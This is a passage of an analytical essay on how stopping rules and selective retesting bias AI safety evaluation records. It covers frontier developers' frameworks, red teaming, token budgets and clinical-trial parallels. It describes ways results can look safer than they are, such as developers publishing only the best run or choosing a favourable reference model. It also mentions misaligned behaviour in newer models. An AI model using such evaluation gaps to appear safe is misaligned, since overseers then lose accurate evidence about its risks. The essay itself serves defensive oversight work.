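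The loop returns if another round carries a penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations and a first build that is always available, the right bar for stopping is 0.49. A second build has to beat the first by enough, and often enough, to make up for the penalty. Teams with γ = 0.5 end up with a bar of about 0.08, so they stop after 47 per cent of first builds when they should stop after 31 per cent.

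### When the models themselves change

He assumes that the averages of first and second draws are unknown but fixed, so an old record is as relevant as a new one, and beliefs have time to settle. But AI developers change their models with every release. In the benchmark's nine families, the newer models often behaved quite differently from the older ones. Changes could also differ within a family, as when the larger of two Qwen models improved on its predecessor while the smaller one got worse.

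Real changes also give a biased reader an easy explanation for streaks. In the 2019 version, He describes a basketball fan who underestimates how often a player with 70 per cent accuracy makes four free throws in a row. The true figure is 24 per cent, but the streak surprises the fan so much that the fan decides the player must be "hot". A reviewer who expects reversals and sees two poor builds in a row might likewise decide that a whole model family has become less safe. That explanation could well be true in AI, whereas the fan's may be far-fetched, so the reviewer has less reason to question it.

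If the average changes between releases, a bar can rise while the loop is operating. Suppose safety scores improve by 0.1 standard deviations with each release. Each team reads only the previous release's record and assumes nothing has changed. With independent draws and γ = 0.5, the bar eventually rises by 0.1 per release but stays 0.47 below the right one, compared with 0.34 when the average is fixed. If scores worsen by 0.1 per release, the bar eventually falls by 0.1 per release and stays 0.21 below the right one.

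## Finding the stopping rule behind an AI evaluation

Developers rarely publish a stopping rule under that name, so a reviewer usually has to infer it from the policies a team follows when it decides to test again, skip a test or release a model. The table lists five arrangements, and an evaluation may combine several of them.

| Arrangement | One draw | What ends testing | The bar | What the record lacks |
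|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add protections and retest | An assessment of the model with its current protections | An acceptable result | Absolute on paper | Repeat assessments of a model that passed |
| Screen, then test in depth | A cheap test, or the costly one that follows an alarm | A reassuring screen | Absolute, but adjustable | In-depth tests of models that raised no alarm |
| Rely on an earlier model | A comparison with that model | A close enough match | Set by the earlier model | Outside tests of the new model |
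| Red-team until something fails | One attempt to provoke harmful output | The first harmful output | Absolute: one failure is enough | Other weaknesses |
| Work to a budget or deadline | One run | Time or money runs out | None | Anything the model would have done later |

### Adding protections until the risk is acceptable

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which includes the safety chapter, contains the closest match to the hiring managers' search. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable adds protections and assesses the model again. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the full code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

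The managers in He's paper meet at most two candidates, while a company can repeat this process as often as it likes. A manager's second candidate is also a different person, whereas a company may keep the same model and put stronger filters around it. If the filters work, the second assessment will be better because of them, not because of luck. If users can get around any filter, the second assessment will probably be poor too. A reviewer who sees a failure followed by a pass therefore needs to know what the company changed in between.

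On paper, the bar is absolute. The companies base their risk tiers on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond the model's reach. They then add a safety margin, which must allow for several kinds of uncertainty, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. One of the code's examples is the accuracy of similar past assessments.

The record of how accurate past assessments were can move the bar, though not in the way He describes. If earlier assessments turned out too favourable, the company should widen its margin, so pessimism raises the bar here. But the company rarely learns that an assessment was too favourable. It reassesses the models that failed, but may hear nothing more about a model that passed unless something goes wrong in use. Its assessments could then look more accurate than they are, and the margin could end up too thin.

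The code calls for some testing after a pass. The six-monthly report on a company's most capable models must use a full assessment, although the company need not repeat the parts of earlier assessments that still apply. It can skip the report if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will reach the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. This testing provides results from after a pass, which the hiring managers never see. But most of these results come after the model has changed, so a worse second result may be due to the change.

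The AI Office can reconstruct more of the search than the public can. It receives all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks, a comparison of scores across versions of the model, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. The code doesn't require companies to report the number of rounds or their order. However, they must keep records of their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, which partly answers Martino Lena's objection that nobody requires them to disclose such choices. The AI Office could ask how many rounds a company went through and what it changed each time. Members of the public can't ask for this, and companies have to publish only high-level descriptions of the results and protections, with some models exempt even from that.

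### Screening first, and testing in depth after an alarm

In-depth tests take experts and time, so developers often begin with automated ones that need less of both. Signatories of the European Commission's code run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a certain amount of training. These don't have to meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation. A worrying result can lead to a broader assessment or a full one, but the company must do a full assessment before a model's first release even if the lighter results are reassuring. The gaps in the record therefore fall mostly between full assessments.

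OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives screening a larger role. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model before release. For each test, it sets in advance the score that would indicate the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. An internal safety group reviews the results. If no score reached its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the dangerous level and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI says it needs tests that can keep up with its model improvements, which are now more frequent and sometimes involve no major new training.

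Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. For later versions, the company first uses the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks to check whether its abilities have changed materially. The company does another full assessment only if they have and the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

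Such records lack in-depth results for models that passed the screen. Suppose a developer screens 100 models, the screen flags 24, and deeper tests confirm that 16 of those are dangerous. Very different screens could have produced these figures.

| | Screen that misses 20% of dangerous models | Screen that misses 50% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 24 | 24 |
| Alarms that deeper tests confirm | 16 | 16 |
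| Dangerous models that raise no alarm | 4 | 16 |
| Dangerous models in total | 20 | 32 |

The record contains only the first two rows. A reader who counts the models without an alarm as safe will conclude that 16 per cent are dangerous, which is too low in both cases, while one who treats the deeply tested models as typical will put the figure at two thirds, which is far too high. Treating the deeply tested models as typical repeats the mistake described earlier for builds that share weaknesses, since alarms in the screen and in the deep test often have the same cause.

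OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how it meets its legal obligations, that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. This lets fewer dangerous models through when the first screening result is unclear, but it doesn't help when that result is conclusive but wrong.

Alert thresholds can also change in light of earlier results. When a model sets off one of Google DeepMind's alerts, the company examines how close the model is to the dangerous level. If the model is far from it and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was badly placed, but the evidence comes only from models that set it off. The company would find false alarms but not the dangerous models the alert missed, so over time the evidence could favour a less sensitive alert. The company's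 framework also allows it to adjust thresholds if rapid progress makes the safety buffer too small.

After the screening, Google DeepMind considers what other publicly available models can do, and how well protected they are, when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. OpenAI similarly considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. This standard depends on other models rather than on what the company expects from another round of its own work, so it is neither absolute nor relative in He's sense. A competitor can lower it by releasing a capable model with weak protections, even if everyone reads the record correctly.

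### How OpenAI tested Astra

OpenAI continued to evaluate its model Astra after first warning that it might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, based on several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

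The August result and the later evaluations both came out on the dangerous side, which is a bad streak in the terms used earlier. If the August result had been reassuring, the framework would have allowed the safety group to recommend no further action, and there might have been no second result. A later evaluator therefore can't judge from Astra alone how often a second evaluation changes the answer. She would also need second evaluations of models that seemed harmless at first.

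The capability rating did not settle whether OpenAI would release the model. Under the framework, a Critical rating halts development until the company has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

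Two searches therefore took place at once. The first was to find out how dangerous the model was, and a confident answer in either direction could have ended it. The second, which resembles the hiring managers' search, ended when it produced protections acceptable for a release. A reviewer who wants to know whether the loop could operate at OpenAI should look for the history of those protections: how many versions the company tried in those four weeks, which ones failed, and what it expected from another month of work.

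Testing also continued after the release. The changelog of the GPT-6 Astra system card from OpenAI (2026) shows that by 22 September the company had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and had added Astra's results on the new versions. Post-release results are valuable because a search that stops at acceptance doesn't produce them. Because the test changed, a reader can't treat the new score as another draw from the same source, even though the model's name is the same. But if a card gives a model's scores on both versions of a test, a reader can estimate how much the change affected the score, which makes it easier to compare the next model with older ones.

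### Relying on an earlier model

A developer can also avoid a round of testing by showing that a new model is about as safe as an old one. Under the European Commission's code, the old model (the "safe reference model") must meet three conditions. First, it must either have gone on the market before the code appeared or have passed the full assessment and been reported on to the AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about how the model works and what it can do. It is assumed to know this about its own models. Third, the developer must have no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

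The new model must then resemble the reference model in every respect that matters for the risk in question. The company must not foresee any materially different way harm could occur. On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of ability, where a lower score is safer, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk. It must also know of no other difference between the models that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

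A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, either before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the code also lets the company skip the six-monthly reports and the public summary of its report on the model. The company still has to do its own assessment and send a report to the AI Office.

The last condition covers only "known" differences, and a company that tests less will know of fewer. Ability benchmarks can't replace that testing, because a model with the same abilities may be more inclined to misuse them. In the comparison of nine product families described earlier, misaligned behaviour became more common in four of the newer models, which an evaluator could have found only by testing for it.

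Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than the low-risk Claude Fable 5. Here the comparison is the draw, and the search ends when the match is close enough. The argument is strong if Fable 5 was safe because it lacked the ability to do serious damage, since a model with no more ability would lack it too. If Fable 5 was safe because of how it tended to behave, the comparison is little evidence about Opus 5 until someone tests that model's behavior. A reviewer should therefore find out which reason supported the earlier judgment before applying it to the new model.

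### Whether comparisons can form a chain

Suppose model B passes because it resembles model A, which went through a full assessment. If model C could then pass because it resembles B, the outside evidence would get older with every release, and small differences could add up. If each model is allowed to score up to one point higher than the one before on a test of dangerous ability, the tenth model after A could score ten points higher than A, even though no comparison showed a difference of more than one point.

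The code leaves some doubt about whether C can be compared with B. A reference model must have completed the full assessment unless it predates the code. A company might argue that B has done so, because B went through every part that the code requires of it. But another passage counts against this reading. If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the company has six months either to find another reference or to treat the dependent model like any other, which includes completing the exempted parts of the full assessment. If those parts still need completing, B had not completed the full assessment, and C would have to be compared with A.

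On this stricter reading, a chain has only one link. Even on the looser reading, the company would still have to test each new model itself and leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, but evidence from outsiders could be missing from one release to the next.

Models from before the code are another weak point, since they may never have had a full assessment of the kind the code describes. This matters less for the most advanced models, because AI has improved so much since July 2025 that a leading model of late 2026 would score well above those older models and fail the comparison. The exemption is more useful to a company that releases a smaller or cheaper model.

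A company can also search through possible reference models and stop at the first one that gives the result it wants. Suppose it has four candidates with the same true ability, and measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the four measured scores will on average be about one point above the true figure. If the company chooses that model as its reference, a new model that is one point more capable than any of the four can appear only equal to it. The company has to justify its choice of reference in its report, but the code doesn't require it to name the other models it considered. The six-month rule allows the same kind of search, because a company that loses one reference may look for another.

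Google DeepMind's framework prevents such a chain more directly. The company checks a later version for new abilities by comparing it with the last version that had a full assessment. In the ten-model example, each comparison would be with A, so the difference would keep growing until it triggered a new assessment.

OpenAI's framework does not ordinarily require extra safety measures for a model that the company makes by shrinking or further training one that was below the "High" threshold, unless there is reason to believe that the new model is significantly more capable. As with "known" in the European code, a company is more likely to have such a reason if it has tested the new model.

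A note in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in principle, suggesting that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models, so that a new release would not always need its own. The note is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow on its own, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic skips tests. If regulators adopted the idea, the record would contain one result for a whole category, and readers could not see how much the models within it varied.

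### Red teaming that ends at the first failure

Red teamers attack a model to see whether they can make it do something harmful. A team that wants to know only whether this is possible can stop at the first success. The European Commission's code lists red teaming among its evaluation methods but doesn't specify when it should end. It does mention repeated runs under different conditions as a sign of sound testing, which is an argument against stopping at the first success.

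Here each attempt is a draw, and the search stops after a bad result. As explained earlier, a reader who expects luck to reverse will therefore be too optimistic.

Suppose an attack works on one attempt in ten, and many teams each keep trying until they succeed once. If a reader divides one by each team's number of attempts and averages the results, she gets 0.26 instead of 0.10, because the teams that succeeded early pull the average up. She gets the right answer if she divides the total number of successes by the total number of attempts, but she can't do this with reports that give only the harmful output and leave out the number of attempts.

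Stopping at the first failure also hides the model's other weaknesses. Suppose a model has five, and the red team always finds one if any are left. If the team stops each round at the first weakness it finds and the developer repairs only that one, the record will show five failed rounds and then a pass. If the team had searched until it found all five, the developer could have repaired them together, and the record would show one failure and then a pass. Only one of the five retests passes in the first record, while the single retest in the second passes, although the model and the repairs are the same.

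A later team that reads the first record might reasonably conclude that another round is unlikely to help. If its bar is relative, it may then accept a worse model. This pessimism can arise without any false belief about luck, because the red team stops after bad results while the development process around it stops after good ones. A reviewer should find out whether the red team kept testing after its first successful attack before treating a string of failures as a sign that the model is hard to repair.

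Anthropic plans to improve its own red teaming until it is better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The red team could hardly show that it had met this goal if it stopped at its first discovery.

A red team that finds nothing usually stops when its budget runs out. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has a 37 per cent chance of failing a hundred times in a row. A report that the red team found no harmful output therefore means little without the number of attempts.

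### Budgets and deadlines

A budget that ends testing regardless of the result doesn't trigger He's mechanism, because runs of good results stay in the record. But a budget can end a test before a model has shown what it can do.

Stopping rules affect the results of AI agents, which work on a task over many steps. An agent that succeeds can stop early, but one still working when the budget runs out is marked as a fail. That result is statistically censored, because the record shows only that success would have taken longer than the budget allowed. On a test of a dangerous ability, such a fail looks reassuring even though the agent may have succeeded with a larger budget.

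In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which described experiments with the security company Irregular on how larger budgets affect agents' results. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a cybersecurity task, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps. Models released in November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

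Success rates in AISI's tests rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If the gain is constant, that is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the threshold for stronger protections were 20 per cent, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator with a budget of 10 million would measure 17.5 per cent and report that the model was below the threshold.

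AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* extended the tests to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent, but on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

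Token limits affect the longest tasks most, because an agent generally needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that a leading model could complete at least 80 per cent of the time. These were about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million.

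The bias remains when successive models are compared under the same budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the preceding year, the upward trend in the length of cybersecurity tasks was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. A reviewer who inherits a series of scores from the same small budget will therefore underestimate both how capable the latest model is and how fast the danger is growing. This error makes the models look safer than they are, whatever the reviewer believes about luck, and it could mask some of the pessimism that He's mechanism would produce.

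Evaluators can reduce the problem by continuing until extra spending brings little improvement. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this common practice but points out that it gives no definite answer if the score never levels off. A fixed budget can also make models easier to tell apart, since unlimited spending could bring them all close to full marks. A score that has levelled off isn't always the model's limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the test setup can also hold an agent back, and recommends reporting how performance changes with computing power instead of a single score.

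A single attempt is often cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, running 200 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $10,000 per model. For a company about to release a leading model, time may be scarcer than money. The European Commission's code gives 20 working days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that rapid release cycles leave evaluators less time even as the tests get longer.

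A deadline can also turn into a stopping rule that depends on the result. Suppose a team has time for one test of each model, but its managers allow another week whenever a model fails. The team then stops after a pass and tests again after a failure, even though the deadline officially ends testing. Its record will look like that of the hundred made-up models, with streaks of bad results but none of good ones. To detect this, a reviewer needs each evaluation's planned and actual end dates, and should check whether the extensions all followed bad results.

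## Estimating safety from an inherited record

A reviewer who inherits the record of the hundred made-up models can summarise it in several ways, some of them badly wrong. Each test in that example had a 0.6 probability of a pass, and only the 40 models that failed their first test took a second.

| Summary | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| First tests only | 60 / 100 | 0.60 |
| All tests pooled | 84 / 140 | 0.60 |
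| Average of each model's own pass rate | (60 × 1 + 24 × 0.5 + 16 × 0) / 100 | 0.72 |
| Each model's last test | 84 / 100 | 0.84 |
| All tests of the models that took two | 24 / 80 | 0.30 |

Pooling means dividing all the passes by all the tests. It works here because the evaluator decides on each test before seeing its result, so every test that takes place has a 0.6 probability of ending in a pass, whatever came before it. Wald's identity, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is the general rule:

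average total of the results = average number of tests × mean of a single result

For one model, the average number of passes is 0.84, which equals the average number of tests (1.4) times the probability of passing each test (0.60). This identity holds for any stopping rule that uses only past results, as long as the test results are independent and have the same mean, and the average number of tests is finite.

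The average of the models' pass rates is too high because it gives every model the same weight, however many tests the model took. Testing stops once a model passes, so a pass on the first test is the model's only result and counts in full, while a pass on the second test is averaged with the earlier failure and counts half.

Pooling has weaknesses too. In a small record it is slightly too favourable, and with ten models the pooled rate averages 0.61. It is also inaccurate if some models are more likely to pass than others. Suppose 50 models pass with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.3, which still averages 0.6. The weaker models fail more often and take most of the second tests, so the pooled rate falls to 75/140, or 0.54. First tests still give 0.60, because every model took exactly one. A reviewer should calculate both figures, because a large gap between them suggests that the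 models differ or that something changed between the tests.

Safety reports usually give one score per model for each test, so a reader who averages the scores gives every model equal weight. If the scores come from final versions, as they do by default in Anthropic's system cards, the average is closer to the table's fourth row than to its second. Pooling requires the numbers of tests and failures, which developers seldom publish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one harm rate with exact figures for both.

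Even exact figures can be hard to use. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the resulting 1,640. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, that number is between 4 and 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 per cent of responses.

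### The dispute over stopping rules

A reviewer can pool results without knowing why testing stopped, but statisticians disagree about whether she needs to know the reason to judge how strong the evidence is.

Suppose a model takes twelve tests, passes nine and fails three, including the last. To judge whether the model passes more than half the time, the reviewer might calculate a p-value, which here is the probability of a result at least this good if the true pass rate were one half. If the evaluator had planned exactly twelve tests, this is the probability of nine or more passes, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If the evaluator had planned to stop at the third failure, it is the probability of at most two failures in the first eleven tests, which is 67/2,048, or 0.033. By the usual standard of 0.05, the same results are statistically significant only under the second plan.

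Bayesians object that the evaluator's plans are not evidence about the model. If the model passes each test with probability p, the probability of this exact sequence is p⁹(1 − p)³ under both plans. The plan determines only whether a thirteenth test is run, so it doesn't affect how well each value of p explains the results. A reader who starts by treating all values of p as equally likely ends up 95 per cent sure that p is above one half under either plan. For the hundred-model record, the expression is p⁸⁴(1 − p)⁵⁶.

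The Bayesian argument assumes that the decision to stop depended only on recorded results or on something unrelated to the model's safety, such as a holiday. If a team stopped because an unrecorded informal trial went badly, the decision to stop is itself evidence about the model.

The reader must also have a correct theory of the results. The managers in He's paper follow Bayes' rule, but they apply it to a mistaken theory of luck, and the size of their error depends on the stopping rule.

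Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would mislead people over many uses, reply that the stopping rule matters because an evaluator can exploit it. Suppose two models are equally safe, and an evaluator compares them after each of five equal batches of tests, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist is then about 14 per cent, not 5. With ten batches it is 19 per cent, and an evaluator who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually find one. With five batches, the final "95 per cent" confidence interval contains the true difference only 86 per cent of the time.

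Bayesian intervals can fail here too. If a reader starts out treating all differences between the models as equally likely, her interval nearly matches the frequentist one, so an evaluator can make it exclude zero by testing for long enough. Bayesians reply that this reader gave no weight to the possibility that the models are equally safe. If she thinks they might be, she should compare that hypothesis with a specific alternative using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

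Likelihood ratios also satisfy part of the frequentist demand. If the models really are equally safe, the ratio in favour of the alternative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it. ter Schure and Grünwald (2019), in *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, compare the ratio to a gambler's winnings. Someone who starts with £1 and reinvests everything in fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20, whatever rule they use to decide when to leave the casino. "Anytime-valid" tests build on this property. A frequentist may still object that a Bayesian's final conclusion depends on her starting beliefs, and a developer and a regulator may start from different ones.

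The likelihood ratio has a practical advantage for someone who inherits a record, because she may not know the stopping rule. In meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, ter Schure and Grünwald argue that no one can fully reconstruct why each study took place. They conclude that valid p-values cannot be calculated, but that likelihood ratios still limit the risk of error.

### Errors that need no gambler's fallacy

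Even a reader who understands how luck affects test scores can overestimate safety if she takes each model's score at face value. Evaluators retest models that do badly, which corrects some of the bad luck, but they rarely retest models that do well, so lucky passes stay in the record.

This is the reverse of the "hot stove" effect that Jerker Denrell and James March described in research on how organisations learn. Someone who has a bad first experience with an option avoids it and never finds out whether the experience was typical, while someone who has a good one tries it again and learns more. Unlucky first impressions therefore last longer than lucky ones, and untried or abandoned options look worse than they are.

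Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe and each passes a test with probability 0.9, while the other 20 are dangerous and each passes with probability 0.3. If each model takes one test, about 78 pass, and 6 of those are dangerous. The evaluator then retests the 22 that failed, without changing them. About 11 pass this time, 4 of them dangerous. The retests pass 7 safe models that had failed by chance, but they also raise the number of dangerous models with a pass from 6 to 10. If the evaluator had instead retested the 78 models that passed, about 4 of the 6 dangerous ones would have failed.

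A reader can allow for this kind of luck by shrinking each score towards the mean. If half of the variance in scores comes from real differences in safety and half from noise, models with above-average scores will on average score 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, but their true safety will be only 0.40 above it. To make this correction, the reader needs to know how noisy the test is, which requires repeated tests of the same model.

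Unreported runs cause a more serious problem, because the evaluator has seen results that the reader hasn't. Suppose a model passes a test with probability 0.6, and its developer runs the test three times independently and publishes only the best result. The published result will be a pass 94 per cent of the time. Neither pooling nor a likelihood ratio can correct this if the reader doesn't know about the other runs.

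Accumulation bias arises when earlier results determine whether later studies happen. Ter Schure and Grünwald point out that it would exist even if researchers published everything. Although each new study is a fair sample, the series that grow long are not representative of all series. The last row of the opening table has this bias. Every model that took two tests had failed the first, so their pooled pass rate is 0.30, even though their second tests alone give the correct rate of 24/40, or 0.60.

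In an example that ter Schure and Grünwald call the "Gold Rush", researchers study a treatment that has no effect. A significant result in the treatment's favour always leads to another study, and a significant result against it ends the series. After a non-significant result, the chance of another study is 10 per cent if the result came from the first study and 2 per cent if it came from a later one. A standard meta-analysis should find a false effect 5 per cent of the time, but it does so in 10 per cent of series that reached two studies and 53 per cent of those that reached five. ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme probabilities to make this increase easy to see, so these are not estimates of real error rates.

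In AI, a worrying result may attract more studies than a reassuring one, as the first warning about Astra did. A review that covers only models with several evaluations would then overstate the danger of AI, as the 0.30 in the table does. Lucky passes and unreported failures make models look too safe, so they can hide or even outweigh the pessimism in He's model.

### What clinical trials show about stopping early

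A clinical trial may stop early if the treatment seems to be working so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for this reason with 424 that did not. The trials covered 63 medical questions, and the reviewers who matched them didn't know their results.

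The comparison used relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. A relative risk of 0.80 means the treatment prevents a fifth of bad outcomes. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the relative risk were 0.80 in the other trials, it would be about 0.57 in the trials that stopped early, an apparent benefit more than twice as large. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials together showed no significant benefit.

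The gap was widest in the trials with the least data. The ratio was 0.37 for trials that stopped before 200 patients had the outcome being studied, such as a heart attack, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. After Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of outcomes, having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference.

Several statisticians reject this analysis. In the letters published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) object that Bassler and colleagues sorted the trials by their results. They compare this to running a drug trial, moving the patients who recovered into the treatment group afterwards, and announcing that the treatment works. In the same exchange, Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes call the difference "both predictable and uninformative". They argue that bias is a property of a procedure, so it makes no sense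 to attribute it to a subset of results. In their view, a reader with one surprising trial should shrink its estimate, and a reader with several should average them all, including those that stopped early.

Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accept that trials that stop early tend to overestimate benefits, but say that existing methods can correct the estimates. They see the overestimation as a poor reason to keep patients on a worse treatment. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney add that the results of some cancer trials that stopped early held up, and that patients got effective drugs sooner.

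Guyatt, Bassler and Montori reply that the overestimate remains even if the comparison includes all the trials, as Goodman recommended earlier. The ratio is then 0.85 instead of 0.71, and they suggest that the best figure may lie between the two. The original comparison gives 0.75 for trials in cancer and blood disease, so the overestimate appears there too. They add that researchers seldom publish corrected estimates. Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005) found in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* that 129 of 143 such trials didn't report an analysis adjusted for early stopping.

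A simulation avoids the problem of sorting real trials by their results, because the researchers set the true effect. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million typical trials, of which 4.7 per cent stopped early for benefit. In those, the true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the reduction observed, and 89 per cent overestimated the benefit. The median overestimate was 14.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points when simulated trials of the same kind ran to completion and had significant results. In large trials that stopped early, the median overestimate was 2.3 points. These results depend on how well new drugs usually work, and Liu and Garrison assumed that half have no effect.

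Leaving out the trials that stopped early can also bias a meta-analysis. Schou and Marschner (2011) studied this effect in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, they found a bias of about 10 to 20 per cent in adequately powered trials that could have stopped halfway but carried on. Including the trials that stopped gave an "essentially unbiased" result.

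The hundred-model record partly supports both sides. The 60 models tested only once have a pass rate of 1.00, and the other 40 have a rate of 0.30. The rate is 0.60 only when the two groups are combined. As the critics say, the gap between the groups comes entirely from sorting the models by their first result. But a reader who sees only one of the 60 single passes will still be too optimistic, as Bassler and colleagues warn.

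A later study can correct an exaggerated result, but only if someone runs it. Murad, Guyatt and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published*, looked for follow-ups to 207 trials that had stopped early for benefit and found them for 102, or 49 per cent. They found no clear link between a trial's quality or precision and whether it was followed up.

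Murad and colleagues describe a trial of bisoprolol, a heart drug, in patients having surgery on their blood vessels. The trial stopped early because the drug seemed to prevent so many heart attacks and deaths. Guidelines in Europe and the United States recommended it. Later trials found a smaller reduction in heart attacks, along with more strokes and possibly more deaths.

### How little a clean sheet may prove

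Many safety records contain no harmful results. Kaur calculates how much such a record should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model produces harm on either 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent of prompts. The chance of getting through 520 prompts without harm is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 per cent, at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77 per cent, at the lower one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher rate a 44 per cent chance.

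The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms. If the two possible rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the more dangerous model falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. A modest-sized benchmark is enough at these rates, but shifting the odds tenfold takes 4,602 prompts at 0.1 per cent and 46,049 at 0.01 per cent.

A reader can also calculate the highest harm rate reasonably compatible with a record of no harmful responses. For 520 prompts, the upper limit is 0.57 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about one harmful response in 174. This limit assumes that the prompts are independent, but test designers often write many variations on the same idea. If the prompts come in families of 25, and responses within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

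Unreported attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose a developer runs up to three fresh batches of 520 prompts, stops at the first clean one and publishes only that batch. The chance of getting a clean batch is 93 per cent for the more dangerous model and 99 per cent for the safer one. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.94, so the reader can learn almost nothing from the published result about which model she has.

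Better tests can tell a reviewer more than larger ones. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that provokes harm from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If a single campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If the campaign instead provoked harm from 85 per cent of acceptable models, the ratio would be 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. A reviewer therefore can't interpret a campaign that found nothing without knowing how the same procedure performs on a model known to be dangerous and on an acceptable one. According to Kaur, developers almost never publish the rate for dangerous models.

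Adding more test prompts of one kind cannot show how a model behaves on prompts of another kind. Kaur compared two common safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers type.

### Working through the record

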